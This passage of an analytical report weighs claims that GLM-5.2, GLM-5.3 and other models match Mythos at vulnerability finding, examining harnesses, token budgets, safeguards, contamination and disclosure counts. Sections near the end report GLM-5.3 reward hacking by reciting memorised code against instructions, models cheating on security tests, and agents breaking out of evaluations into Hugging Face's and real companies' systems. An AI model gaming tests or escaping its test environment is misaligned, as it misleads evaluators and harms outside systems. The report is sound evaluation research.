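David and Gervais, of University College London, ran a stricter version. They gave each model the right file for six vulnerabilities linked to Mythos and allowed three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the known vulnerability in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in none. Most of the 53 reports the models submitted described a plausible but different problem in the same file. Some of those problems may have been real, because David and Gervais checked only whether a report matched the known vulnerability.

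The study is a poor guide to how the three companies compare because the Claude and Kimi models it tested are much older than GPT-5.5. It calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the version number it lists is dated May 2025. The Kimi version is from July 2025.

The next table shows what happened to the same two vulnerabilities as models received less help.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD vulnerability | OpenBSD vulnerability |
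|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with some explanation | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model split up | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | The file or files | GPT-5.5: 3 of 3; Claude: 1 of 3; Kimi K2: 0 of 3 | No model, in 9 attempts |

Kimi K2 appears in two of these tests. It recognised the FreeBSD vulnerability every time Aisle showed it the function, but never when David and Gervais gave it the files, nearly 3,000 lines in total. The prompts and tools also differed, so the extra code may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model that can recognise a vulnerability may fail to find it even in the right file, and none of these tests required a model to search a whole operating system.

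*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, covers more models. It tested each model once on each of nine vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. The models were told which file to examine but not what to look for. GPT-5.5, MiMo and a version of Google's small Gemma 4 did best, with four out of nine each, though Gemma had extra attempts because its software kept crashing. The author had expected the models to do better, and called the data too sparse to prove anything.

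The author included only vulnerabilities that Claude Opus could recognise when told where they were. This removed any that might have been beyond it altogether, which makes other models look closer to Mythos. But the test also favours Mythos, because all nine vulnerabilities were on the list only because Mythos had already found them. Mythos was not run on the test, so it in effect scores nine out of nine, though it might have missed some in a single new run. The other replications also favour Mythos in this way. A fairer test would include vulnerabilities that other models had found first, and would run Mythos on them too.

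### How GLM-5.2 came to "match" Mythos

In late June 2026, several outlets reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The most widely quoted figures came from Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published on 22 June. Semgrep tested ten combinations of model and harness on one type of vulnerability, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A website has an IDOR if a customer can change the order number in a web address and see someone else's order. To find one, a model has to detect that a permission check is missing.

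GLM-5.2 got an F1 of 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with its entry for Opus 4.8 and 4.7. Semgrep's headline named Mythos, but the test didn't include it. The Claude models that GLM-5.2 beat were older or weaker ones that anyone could use.

The figures for Claude Code changed as people repeated them. Semgrep's own text gives 32%, which matches neither result (28% and 37%) and seems to be a rough average of the two. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026), an article for SecureWorld, gives a range of 32–37%, with the apparent average in place of the lower result.

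The claim also became stronger as it was repeated. On 25 June, Axios reported that GLM-5.2 had performed on par with "leading U.S. models" in tests by Semgrep and Graphistry. Four days later, Asokan (2026) wrote in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* that the Wall Street Journal had reported that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. Sivesind's headline of 1 July read "China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding", and the article presented Semgrep and the Journal as having reached the same conclusion. Semgrep could not have reached it, because it had no result for Mythos. Sivesind did warn that nobody had independently verified some of Z.ai's broader claims.

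Graphistry's test does not fill the gap. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the test's 59 security puzzles, level with some American set-ups, while a Claude Opus model in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reported these numbers and concluded that the public results did not prove that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in exploit development or complete attacks. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

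Semgrep did test Mythos two months later, in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), using four codebases in which human reviewers had confirmed 144 IDOR vulnerabilities. Mythos found 20 of them. Among the 17 models and settings tested without Semgrep's own harness, it ranked fifth on precision and fifteenth on recall.

| Semgrep's August test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
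|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% |

GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos in Semgrep's tests, but the comparison has three problems, the first two of which Semgrep acknowledged. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many types of vulnerability, whereas the other models had instructions to look for IDORs. Semgrep also used an AI judge to decide whether Mythos's reports matched the known vulnerabilities, but used fixed matching rules for the other models. Semgrep wrote that the choice of matching rule had changed its numbers enough that it was rerunning the tests.

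The third problem is that Semgrep seems to have used different totals to calculate the models' percentages. It gives GLM-5.2's cost as $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real vulnerability, which works out at about 19 vulnerabilities. But 19 is 16.0% of 119, not of 144, and most of the other models' figures also fit a total of 119. If 119 was the total used for GLM-5.2, Semgrep divided Mythos's finds by a larger number, and Mythos found one more vulnerability than GLM-5.2 did.

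If the two models differed by only one in either direction, they would be about equal on this test, both at a low level. They would match only in spotting missing permission checks, with Mythos running in a product built for a wider job. Mythos is known mainly for its work on memory errors and exploits, which the test does not cover.

Semgrep's results have not been stable either. GLM-5.2's F1 fell from 39% in June to 26.8% in August, on what Semgrep calls its standard dataset. It was ahead of the combined entry for Opus 4.8 and 4.7 in June but well behind Opus 4.7 in August. Semgrep had warned in June that its result came from one task, one dataset and one run. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* concludes that open-weight and cheaper models are catching up on price but have not reached the frontier in detection.

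### What the disclosure counts include

The largest numbers in this debate come from companies' own bug hunts. These numbers mix confirmed vulnerabilities with unchecked reports, and the companies rate severity differently.

| Hunt (2026) | Reported total | Rated serious | Known checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and partners, May | More than 10,000 | All high or critical | No outside check of the total |
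| Anthropic, open-source code, May | 23,019 | 6,202, by the model's own rating | Experts checked 1,752 of the 6,202 |
| Qihoo 360, April | Nearly 1,000 | More than 50 high | The company's own claim |
| Qihoo 360, June | 3,432 | – | Chinese authorities confirmed 105 |
| Z.ai, August | 2,436 | More than 1,000, but accounts of the rating differ | Z.ai worked with Chinese security teams |

The figure "more than ten thousand" comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview. The report first credits the total to Anthropic and about 50 partners, and later to the partners alone. It withholds most details of the partners' finds until users have had time to install the fixes, usually 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix is released.

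The open-source hunt is easier to assess. Experts checked 1,752 of the reports that looked serious, with outside security firms doing almost all of the checking. They found that 90.6% described real vulnerabilities, but agreed that the severity was high or critical in only 62.4% of cases. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 reports would describe high or critical vulnerabilities, which is Anthropic's own estimate. A company that published only its model's severity ratings could make the same hunt appear to have found over 50% more of these vulnerabilities.

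By 2 November, the total number of reports, checked and unchecked, had grown to 37,966, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of them. That rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking reports for review first. The confirmed reports also include vulnerabilities that someone had already reported and ones that the people who maintain the software are unlikely to fix. The totals cover several Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

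Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without an outside check. Maintainers had fixed 629. In June, Bruce Schneier had called the small number of fixes "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026)). Anthropic's explanation in May was that the 90-day period had barely begun, that its count probably missed some fixes and that maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now weaker for the early reports, yet the share fixed is still only about 12%. But slow fixes do not show that the reports are false, and Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to send fewer.

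Z.ai's count covers 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It is unclear how severe the vulnerabilities are. Axios reported that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high on its disclosure site, but SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai's blog, described 1,097 as "medium-to-high". If that group includes medium-severity vulnerabilities, it can't be compared with Anthropic's count of high and critical ones.

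The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 claimed in April to have found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, some of them in Microsoft Office (Insurance Journal (2026)). SecurityWeek reported that just over 50 were high-severity. By June the company had claimed 3,432, but Chinese authorities had confirmed only 105, or 3%, and Reuters could not verify the claims, according to Quartz (2026). The company's chairman, Zhou Hongyi, said that its system was equivalent to Mythos even though Chinese models remained 20–30% behind in basic ability. He credited the system's security data and tools with making up the difference, so even he was claiming a match between systems, not models.

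Outsiders may find 360's claims especially hard to check. The it-daily article *AI vulnerability scanning* notes that Chinese law requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before publishing them. It also quotes an analyst, Benincasa, who thought that 360's AI fell short of the reasoning described for Mythos.

Dividing the totals by the number of projects does not make them comparable. Z.ai reported about nine vulnerabilities per project. Anthropic's May figures give about 23 per project, counting everything its model flagged, but its November figures give about seven, counting only what it sent to maintainers. Anthropic is therefore far ahead of Z.ai or slightly behind it, depending on the stage at which you count. The totals may also overlap. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Red Hat engineer Lang (2026) advised people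 to assume that anyone who asks a language model a similar question will find the same vulnerabilities.

Comparisons within one organisation avoid some of these problems. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations published 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. These increases are hard to dismiss as marketing, but they reflect more searching as well as better models. Nobody has published a hunt in which GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2 searched the same versions of Firefox with the same budget.

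## Check that the models were tested under the same conditions

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, which avoids the main problem with comparing bug hunts. But testers still choose the harness, the time limit, the number of attempts and whether safeguards stay on. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the few points that separate the models in a typical parity claim.

### Harness

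ExploitBench measures how much the harness matters, because Lee and Brumley ran the same models on the same 41 vulnerabilities in more than one set-up. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities on which each model gained access to memory inside V8's sandbox.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common harness, no reminders | 13 | 16 | 35 |
| Common harness, with reminders | 22 | 8 | 37 |
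| OpenAI's Codex harness | 20 | – | – |

Gemini went from ahead of GPT-5.5 to far behind it because of the reminders and the technical failures that came with them. Mythos Preview led by a wide margin with or without the reminders. Codex helped GPT-5.5 about as much as the reminders did, and cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10.

A harness built for one kind of task can make a larger difference. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS ran two of Z.ai's models on CyberGym in a harness that selects instructions to suit the type of vulnerability and checks each input file in five ways before submitting it. GLM-5.2 solved 93.6% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 77.2% in Z.ai's results, and GLM-5.3 solved 95.0%, compared with 84.5%. The older model therefore did better in NSFOCUS's harness than the newer one did in Z.ai's. NSFOCUS is promoting its own system, so these figures need an outside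 check. They also don't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%, because NSFOCUS did not run Mythos 5.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar ability. In one of their examples, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on a coding benchmark when run in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Another coding study, summarised in *Doc2Harness* (2026), found that the harness and the model had about equal effects, of 27.4 and 29.4 points respectively.

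Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models, which are the ones parity claims are about. ExploitBench therefore doesn't contradict them, even though no set-up brought GPT-5.5 anywhere near Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits. ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work* gives an example with comparable models from security testing, in which open-weight models reached 52 of 54 targets and closed models 48. The author drew no conclusion from this four-target difference because changes to the harness had moved the results by more than that.

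Graphistry compared GLM-5.2 with a Claude Opus model in a different harness. Opus solved more puzzles, but the result cannot show that Opus is better than GLM-5.2 or that Graphistry's harness improves a model. To separate the two effects, Graphistry would have to report results for both models in both harnesses.

Testers can run all the models in one common harness, or look for the best harness for each. A common harness shows which model does better with the same tools, but it may suit one model more than another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score changed by less than one point across harnesses. Choosing Codex instead of Claude Code as the common harness would therefore shift the gap between these two models by more than 20 points.

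Testing each model in its best harness shows what a skilled user could get from it. Irregular reports some of its results this way in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But a model can score higher in such a test because someone worked harder on its harness. A parity claim is most convincing if the models match both in a common harness and in their best ones. If they match in only one of these setups, whoever makes the claim should say which.

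### Tokens, turns, time and money

Every test also limits how much a model can do, whether in tokens, turns, hours or dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% on AISI's cyber ranges.

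A low token limit can make an older model look much closer to a newer one than it would at a higher limit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. AISI estimated that the longest tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

A token limit also puts models that use many tokens at a disadvantage. Suppose model A needs 1 million tokens for each step of an attack and model B needs 3 million. With a limit of 30 million, A can take 30 steps and B only 10, even if B would get as far as A without the limit. Real models can differ this much. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. ExploitBench limits turns, not tokens,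 so Mythos Preview's longer output did not put it at a disadvantage.

Two limits of "one million tokens" can also allow very different amounts of work, depending on how tokens are counted. A model typically rereads its earlier work at every turn, so a plain count includes the same text many times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. A run with 0.5 million output tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 50 million total input tokens would count as 1.7 million tokens by this method and 50.5 million by a plain count.

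Lee and Brumley limited turns because a time limit penalises models on slow services and a cost limit penalises expensive ones. They note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models took about eight times as many turns as others. Models given equal turns can still use unequal resources. An average ExploitBench run cost $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $6 with GLM-5.1.

The ExploitGym results in Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* show how a time limit can favor a faster model. In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved 36. Z.ai adjusted the times to each model's typical speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Excluding time spent running tools, GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 about 290,000. Kimi K3 would need six hours to write about as much as GLM-5.3 does in two. In six hours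 it solved 70 tasks, which reduces the gap from 69 tasks to 35.

Both comparisons are useful. Speed would matter to an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before users install the fix, but someone asking which model reasons better would want to remove its effect.

Comparing models at equal cost would give yet another result. AISI allowed every model 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, but the runs cost very different amounts at the developers' advertised prices.

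| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Runs for $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | Almost 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 71 |

The value of 71 cheap runs compared with one expensive run depends on how often the cheap model succeeds. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 1% chance of completing the range in each run, 71 independent runs would give it about a 51% chance of at least one success. If it can never get past a certain step, more runs won't help. AISI's ten runs are too few to distinguish a 1% chance from zero.

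AISI also compared costs on its short security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An equal-cost comparison would heavily favour the cheaper models on work they can already do reliably. Whether they would also have an advantage on harder work is unknown, and finding out would require spending the same sum on each model. Prices also change, and AISI's actual costs may have differed because it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

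Ideally, testers should plot each model's success against tokens and against dollars. If they can publish only one score, they should at least say whether it was still rising when the budget ran out.

### Number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task in any one run. Its expected average over three runs is also 30%, but if the tester counts the task as solved when at least one of three independent runs succeeds, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A second model with a 50% chance per run would look worse if the tester ran it only once, although it would reach about 88% under the three-run rule.

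An average of 30% on a benchmark could also mean that the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case extra runs would not raise its score. A model that averages 30% can therefore have a best-of-three score anywhere from 30% to 66%, and readers cannot convert between the two scores without the results for each task.

Irregular published both kinds of result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (64%) at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of its attempts on average. Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved all 22 of the harder short challenges at least once, but their average success rates in the challenges about avoiding detection were only 56% and 54%.

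A model's average result over several attempts is the better guide to its reliability. Its best result shows what someone could achieve by trying repeatedly. That is realistic for an attacker working on a private copy of a program, but less so for one whose failures might set off an alarm. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts and reports the average and best result for each.

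### Safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so differences between their scores show the effect of safeguards. When Fable 5's filters flag a prompt, the tester may get a refusal instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code switches models automatically and records the switch only in a separate log. A tester who does not check the log may credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

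The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 got 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but got 55.6% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Even on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a general test of command-line work, the filters intervened in 20.9% of trials, and Fable 5 scored 84.3% while Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, according to the reference site Agentpedia.

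The effect is greatest in security work, where Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused almost every question. A cyber score for Fable 5 therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8, or is close to zero if refusals count as failures. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the government testers CAISI and AISI instead ran the American models with system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) turned off. CAISI did the same in its assessment of GLM-5.2 but kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models themselves. That assessment's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are for versions that the general public cannot use.

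The right setting depends on the question:

| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is more skilled? | Filters off | As released, with refusals dealt with |
| What can an ordinary user get? | Filters on | As released |
| What can a determined attacker get? | Filters on, with attempts to get around them | Safeguards removed |

Claims that laboratories are catching up need results from the first setting, because filters don't reflect a model's skill, while claims about the danger from public models need results from the third. In CAISI's separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. A less skilled model can therefore help an attacker more than a better one whose filters block the work.

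### Elicitation

Two testers can use the same harness and budget but put different amounts of effort into getting good results. Developers sometimes help testers. OpenAI gave METR (2026), an independent evaluator, a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex, along with a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for mathematics questions and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

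AISI did no such tuning for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do. If so, the actual lag is a little shorter than the 4 to 7 months it estimated.

Some critics think the shortfall is larger. In an online discussion of the government tests, one argued that Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it probably reached the 100-million limit on The Last Ones before its progress levelled off. The same critic thought that GLM-5.2 performs worse when its context is long, and reported that it did better than Opus 4.6 at security research in a private test. Another participant replied that the leading American models also improve with more tokens.

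The evidence on GLM-5.2 is mixed. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models most closely, so the low limit does not explain their position on those tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It had used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, so heavy token use probably doesn't explain the stall. GLM-5.2 may still have had difficulty with long texts, which a different harness might reduce.

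Special effort seems to have made little difference on ExploitBench. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in early July, its joint assessment with AISI scored it at 24%, and Z.ai's table lists 24.4%. But NSFOCUS's harness raised the same model's CyberGym score by 16 points. "Slightly" therefore looks right for ExploitBench but may understate the effect on other tests. The critic could be right about Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, and running both it and a leading American model with a much higher limit would test this.

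### The settings behind GLM-5.3's scores

Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding vulnerabilities rests on its CyberGym score of 84.5%, against 83.8% for a model listed as "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card for *GLM-5.3* describes Z.ai's own test in some detail:

- GLM-5.3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness at the highest reasoning effort.
- It had one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, with no time limit.
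- It worked inside the container that held the program under test.
- Z.ai removed the program's change history and blocked most websites to prevent cheating.

These settings apply only to GLM-5.3. The card gives none for its rivals' CyberGym scores, and at least one of those scores seems to come from elsewhere. CodingFleet, a website that reviewed Fable 5, lists Mythos 5 at 83.8% on CyberGym and 78.0% on ExploitBench. Z.ai's table lists the same two scores under Fable 5, along with a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 88.0% that Agentpedia gives for Mythos 5. The news outlet KrASIA, reporting on Z.ai's launch, also attributed the two cyber scores to Mythos 5. The column heading therefore appears to be wrong for these rows.

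The result depends on whether GLM-5.3 is compared with Mythos 5 or with the public Fable 5. GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 on CyberGym but is far behind it on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. If the public Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, as Anthropic reports, it would score about 78% on CyberGym and 40% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 would beat it on both. So a headline that GLM-5.3 "beats Fable 5" could be true of the model the public can use but still mislead readers about how skilled Anthropic's model is.

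Developers often copy their rivals' scores. Anthropic, for example, generally takes other companies' figures from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. Small differences between copied scores cannot show which model is better. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 on CyberGym by 0.7 points, or about 11 tasks, but switching to NSFOCUS's harness raised GLM-5.3's own score by 10.5 points. The table shows that the two models' published scores are close, but not that GLM-5.3 is ahead.

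Timing is also a problem in the ExploitGym results. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max itself and adjusted for their public speeds. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a faster internal service and says some runs would have exceeded the time limit at public speed. If Z.ai took Sol's scores from OpenAI, Sol had an advantage. That advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Sol solved 216 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130 in six.

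### What a report should disclose

A report that claims two models match should give the following for each model:

- **Model:** the exact version and its reasoning effort.
- **Source of the score:** who ran the test, and whether the report copied the result from another publication.
- **Tasks:** how many there were, which version of the benchmark they came from and what hints the model received.
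- **Harness:** its name and version, the tools it provides and any reminders it sends.
- **Budget:** every limit on tokens, turns, time or money, how the testers counted tokens, and whether the score was still rising at the limit.
- **Attempts:** how many there were, and whether the score is an average or counts any success.
- **Safeguards:** which ones were on, how many answers the model refused or another model gave, and how the testers scored them.
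- **Elicitation:** what the testers did to improve results, and any help from the developer.
- **Scoring:** the rule for success, which should be the same for both models, unlike in Semgrep's August test.
- **Cost:** the average cost of an attempt and the total cost per success, including failed attempts.

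## Check for remembered answers, rule-breaking and tests that have become too easy

Two models can get the same score on the same test under the same conditions without being equally skilled. One model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may have broken the rules to get them. The test may also be too easy to show which model is stronger.

### Remembered answers

A test is contaminated when its problems or answers are in a model's training data. Benchmarks built from public, repaired vulnerabilities are at risk because developers train models on large amounts of open-source code. If the training data included the repaired photo viewer, with its new length check, a model might recognise the vulnerability in the old version without analysing the code.

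Remembered answers can greatly inflate a model's score. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Rust code, deliberately trained three models on its own test tasks, and all three then scored higher at detecting vulnerabilities. The paper also altered the code so that it no longer looked the same as in training, which cut the inflation in one model's F1 score for picking out the vulnerable lines by 71 points.

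The effect of contamination on CyberGym is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on tasks from before and after each model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. Three models did slightly better on the newer tasks. GPT-4.1 did worse, solving 8 of the 142 newer tasks (5.6%) against 9.7% of the older ones, but with so few solved, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that contamination had little effect.

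That conclusion covers models that solved about one task in ten, and it may not hold for models that solve more than eight in ten. Nobody can repeat the check on a model whose training data runs past April 2025, because every task predates the cut-off. NSFOCUS reported that GLM-5.3 solved 96.4% of the 139 most recent tasks and 94.9% of the rest. Memory of the older tasks therefore doesn't explain its score, but the model may have seen both groups in training.

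Related research also suggests that memory explains only part of models' success. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks in which models repair vulnerabilities. Many of the repairs stopped the known crash but failed the developers' tests. If a model had simply recalled the developers' repair, its repair should have passed those tests too.

### What Irregular found in GLM-5.3

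*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's October tests of GLM-5.3, which provide the most direct evidence about a model in the parity claims. Irregular put new vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. This code sometimes gave an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding the model had already made.

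The model broke no rule in those runs, but it could still have used its memory of the original code to find the answer. Suppose testers delete a length check from a well-known photo viewer. A model that remembers the published code can notice that the check is missing. Comparing code with a remembered version this way doesn't help in a search for unknown vulnerabilities, because the published code never had the check. A test with planted vulnerabilities can therefore overstate a model's skill at finding unknown ones.

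In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly recited code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

A score that counts only correct answers doesn't show any of this, so two models with the same score may not be equally good at finding vulnerabilities. For example, two models might each find 50 planted vulnerabilities, with memory contributing to 40 of model A's finds and 10 of model B's. Without memory, B would still have found at least 40. A could have found anywhere from 10 to 50, since memory may only have confirmed what it had already worked out.

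Irregular's finding is not a reason to mark down GLM-5.3 alone. The company had seen closed models use remembered code too, and Pogorelec gives no percentage for them to compare with the 80%. The tests did not use CyberGym, so readers can't draw any definite conclusion from the figure about GLM-5.3's 84.5% on that benchmark.

### What each remedy misses

Testers have several ways to keep answers away from a model, and each leaves a gap.

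| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities newer than the training cut-off | Remembering the repair | Familiarity with the surrounding code |
| Private tasks | Remembering published answers | Practice on very similar tasks |
| Removing a program's version history | Reading the repair in the project's own records | Anything the model remembers |
| Blocking the internet | Looking up the answer during the test | Anything the model remembers |
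| Planting or altering vulnerabilities | Remembering the original repair | Comparison with remembered code |

Z.ai used the third and fourth remedies when it ran GLM-5.3 on CyberGym. Both stop a model from looking up an answer, but neither affects what it learned in training.

Testing on vulnerabilities newer than a model's training cut-off protects better against remembered answers, but only temporarily, because the next model's training data can include them. Few such vulnerabilities are available at any time, which makes scores less precise.

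As another check, *RealVuln* (2026) includes 120 pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly flag. Remembering only that a file once had a vulnerability doesn't help a model tell the file's safe parts from its unsafe ones, though remembering the exact line still does.

Private tests avoid published answers. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results on 100 private web-security exercises, which models attempt without source code or hints. In late November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21. GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved 12. So American and Chinese models can get similar scores even when neither could have memorised the answers. But BB Arena also offers exercises for training AI models, and a model that had practised on similar ones would have an advantage. Outsiders also can't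 check private tasks for mistakes.

### Breaking the rules of the test

A model that has not memorised an answer may be able to look it up. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 American and Chinese models on 23 security puzzles, with internet access and public solutions available. When no rule forbade looking up answers, 37.1% of the passes involved a shortcut, such as finding a published solution or getting the answer from the test's own files. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but only 26.1% without shortcuts. For some models, the overall pass rate was as much as five times the rate without shortcuts.

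Kouremetis then added instructions against cheating. With the strictest version, the share of runs in which a model cheated or tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found much less cheating. This study may have found more partly because it gave models open internet access. The results are close to a worst case, but they show why testers should read the records of successful runs.

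Tencent (2026) checked for rule-breaking when it ran its security system, built on Z.ai's GLM-5.1, on CyberGym. It left internet access open but told the system not to search for known vulnerabilities. It then had an AI review every successful run, and discarded and repeated the 127 in which the system had made forbidden searches. Tencent also lowered its first score from 85.1% to 84.0% after learning that the system had received feedback CyberGym's rules don't allow. That 1.1-point correction is larger than the 0.7-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 in Z.ai's table.

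Rule-breaking can go beyond looking up answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that the evaluation had restricted the agents' network access. A statement that testers blocked the internet is therefore weaker evidence than network records showing that the block held. Siddik also describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real companies' systems from a test that their instructions described as an offline simulation.

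These incidents involved American models, and all but one of the models in Kouremetis's study cheated when no rule forbade it. A test's protections and records are therefore a better guide to whether a model cheated than the country it comes from.

### Tests that have become too easy

CyberGym went from very hard to nearly solved in about a year.

| Date | Model or system | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
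| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 84.5% |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's security system | 97% |

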